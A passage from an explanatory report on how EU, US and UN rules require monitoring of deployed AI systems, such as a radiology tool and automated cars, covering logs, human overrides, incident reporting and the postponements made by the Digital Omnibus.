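|---|---|---|
| 12, logs | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically records events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 14, human oversight | Provider, with measures for the deployer to carry out | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop it |
| 26, deployer duties | Deployer | Assign competent people, monitor the system, tell the provider about risks, suspend use if necessary, and keep logs under its control for at least six months |
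| 72, post-market monitoring | Provider | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, under a written plan |
| 73, serious incidents | Provider | Report to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of the incident, or 10 days after a death |

These duties don't guarantee that a monitoring team will have data on overrides. Article 14 protects the radiologist's power to override the tool, but neither it nor Article 12 expressly requires anyone to count how often she does so. Article 72 allows the manufacturer, as provider, to use data from deployers but doesn't give it a general right to the hospital's override log. The hospital and the manufacturer therefore need to agree by contract which counts to exchange and how often.

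Six months is also a short time to keep logs. It covers the example hospital's 30-day wait for diagnoses, but doctors may find a missed breast cancer up to two years after screening. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could not link that cancer to the tool's decision.

Incident reports are a poor way to find drift. Most of the tool's extra errors on scanner B never harm anyone because a radiologist corrects them, and a missed cancer may not be discovered for months. The 15-day reporting period starts only when the provider learns of the incident. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because separate EU rules already require manufacturers to report serious harm to patients.

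### Later dates and old systems

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. For systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as some that prioritize emergency patients, the rules take effect on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in regulated products, including medical devices, they take effect on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

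The postponement covers only the part of the Act that contains Articles 12, 14 and 26. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the general start date, 2 August 2026, is unchanged for provisions without a date of their own. Articles 72 and 73 therefore formally apply already, but they appear to have no systems to apply to until the postponed article that defines high-risk systems takes effect.

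The Omnibus also replaced the planned mandatory template for the monitoring plan with guidance and a voluntary template, which the Commission will publish by 2 September 2027. The European Parliament and Council argue that this lets providers fit their monitoring to their own organisation. It also makes manufacturers less likely to report comparable figures.

The Act will apply to a high-risk system first sold before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption depends on when the first unit was sold, so a hospital could buy a new copy of an old model in 2030 that would still be exempt. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

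This exemption suits these systems poorly because they can fail without any change to their design. The update on scanner B, for example, changed the scanner but not the tool's design. The medical-device rules still require the manufacturer to monitor its product, but the hospital would not have the Act's duties to monitor the tool and keep its logs.

The Omnibus makes it easier to monitor AI systems for bias. A new Article 4a allows deployers as well as providers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect bias that could endanger health or lead to discrimination. They may do so only if other data would not suffice, and they must delete the data afterwards and not pass it to anyone else. A hospital could therefore calculate the tool's error rate for each ethnic group, but could not send the underlying records to the manufacturer under this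 rule. Article 4a does not require deployers to look for bias.

### Machines and cars under EU law

The AI Act mostly leaves machinery and motor vehicles to their own laws. The Omnibus moved machinery into this group, and the Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's articles on logs, human oversight, monitoring and incidents. They do not have to reflect Article 26, which gives the hospital its duty to monitor, so a factory that uses an AI-controlled press may have no equivalent duty.

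Some factory systems will fall outside the high-risk class because the Omnibus excludes AI that serves only convenience, performance or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A model that schedules pump maintenance from vibration readings could therefore be high-risk in a chemical plant but not in a bottling plant.

In its guide *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman expects future technical rules for cars to take in the Act's requirements gradually. Medical devices could end up being treated like machinery. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published that December to ease the rules on medical devices, would also amend the list that determines how the AI Act applies to each product. Under the Omnibus, adopted seven months later, the Act still applies directly to medical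 devices.

### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA mainly regulates manufacturers. US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but they can choose whether to report malfunctions that hurt nobody. The 18 overrides on scanner B would not by themselves require the hospital to report anything.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI in medical devices that covers a product's whole life. It suggests that manufacturers describe in their applications how they will collect performance data after release, detect a decline and respond to it. Like the oximeter guidance, it would not be binding even if finalized.

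A predetermined change control plan describes the changes a manufacturer intends to make, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their risks and benefits. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For the example tool, a plan might allow a separate threshold for each version of the scanner's software, provided that the tool still flags at least 80% of cancers on a test set of 300. The manufacturer could then respond to the next scanner update within weeks. But it would first have to learn of the update, and the plan does not oblige hospitals to report one.

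The FDA's *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (30 September 2025) asks for practical experience. It notes that tests on old data or fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It asks which methods hospitals already use at scale, what triggers a closer investigation, and how to balance expert review with automated monitoring. One question is about how users' behaviour affects performance, but none covers overrides or how manufacturers and hospitals should divide the work.

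The FDA's request for comment creates no duty to monitor, and it states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The law firm Covington notes that most of the agency's earlier guidance on evidence from routine care concerned one-time studies, whereas this request emphasises continuous monitoring. Covington adds that the FDA left open how it would use the answers, which were due by 1 December 2025. Taylor's article of October 2026 reports that the FDA will give priority to guidance on AI in the coming year, so more definite recommendations may follow.

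### Crash reports and data recorders in cars

In the United States, NHTSA ordered companies in 2021 to report crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The order covers crashes in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, companies had five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those in which someone died or went to hospital.

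The order gives the regulator data on only one kind of outcome, crashes. It doesn't require companies to report a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. It also doesn't require them to report total mileage, so a rise in crashes may only mean that a fleet has grown.

European countries and Japan, but not the United States, apply UN rules that come closer to monitoring overrides. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. Each car must have a recorder that stores when the system switched on or off, when it asked the driver to take over, and when the driver overrode it by steering, braking or accelerating. The recorder is mainly meant to establish who was in control at a given moment, such as before a crash. The regulation does not require manufacturers to publish an override rate, although the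 recorder stores the events needed to calculate one.

The same regulation requires manufacturers to have a process for monitoring safety-relevant incidents on the road and to report critical ones to the authority that approved the system. A draft UN regulation for automated driving in general included a broader form of this, called in-service monitoring and reporting. This monitoring would give authorities evidence from normal operation as well as from tests before approval.

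### How heavy should the duties be?

The case for lighter duties is partly about cost. The European Parliament and Council justify the postponement by pointing out that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more expensive than expected. A company that has to build a monitoring system before the standard exists may have to rebuild it once the standard is published.

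Small hospitals have a further argument, because the number of scans an audit needs depends on the certainty required and hardly at all on the size of the hospital. The audit of 300 unflagged scans described earlier takes 25 hours at five minutes a scan. If it is done once a year, it covers about one scan in 1,200 at the example hospital, but one in 61 at a hospital with 50 scans a day.

Privacy is another reason for restraint. Data sent to a manufacturer can leak. A log of overrides also records how each radiologist works, which could discourage radiologists from overriding the system, as Urmson feared would happen with test drivers.

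One argument for heavier duties is that manufacturers and hospitals have reasons not to look for faults, while patients whose cancers are missed bear the harm if nobody does. A manufacturer that finds a fault may have to pay for a recall, and a hospital that finds one loses a tool it has paid for. Voluntary disclosure has also had poor results, as Senator Markey's questions to the driverless-car companies showed.

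Much of the conflict disappears if each party does the monitoring that its own data allow. A small hospital can log overrides, device versions and the number of reviewed decisions at little cost, because software does most of the logging. The AI tool's manufacturer can combine these counts across sites and run the statistics once for everyone. The hospital keeps the figures for individual radiologists to itself, and several small hospitals share one audit. This would still leave out the scanner's manufacturer. The AI Act requires suppliers of an AI system's components to give its provider the information it needs, but a scanner that merely produces the images is probably not a component of the tool. The hospital should therefore require in its purchase contract that the scanner's manufacturer announce every change to image processing before installing it.
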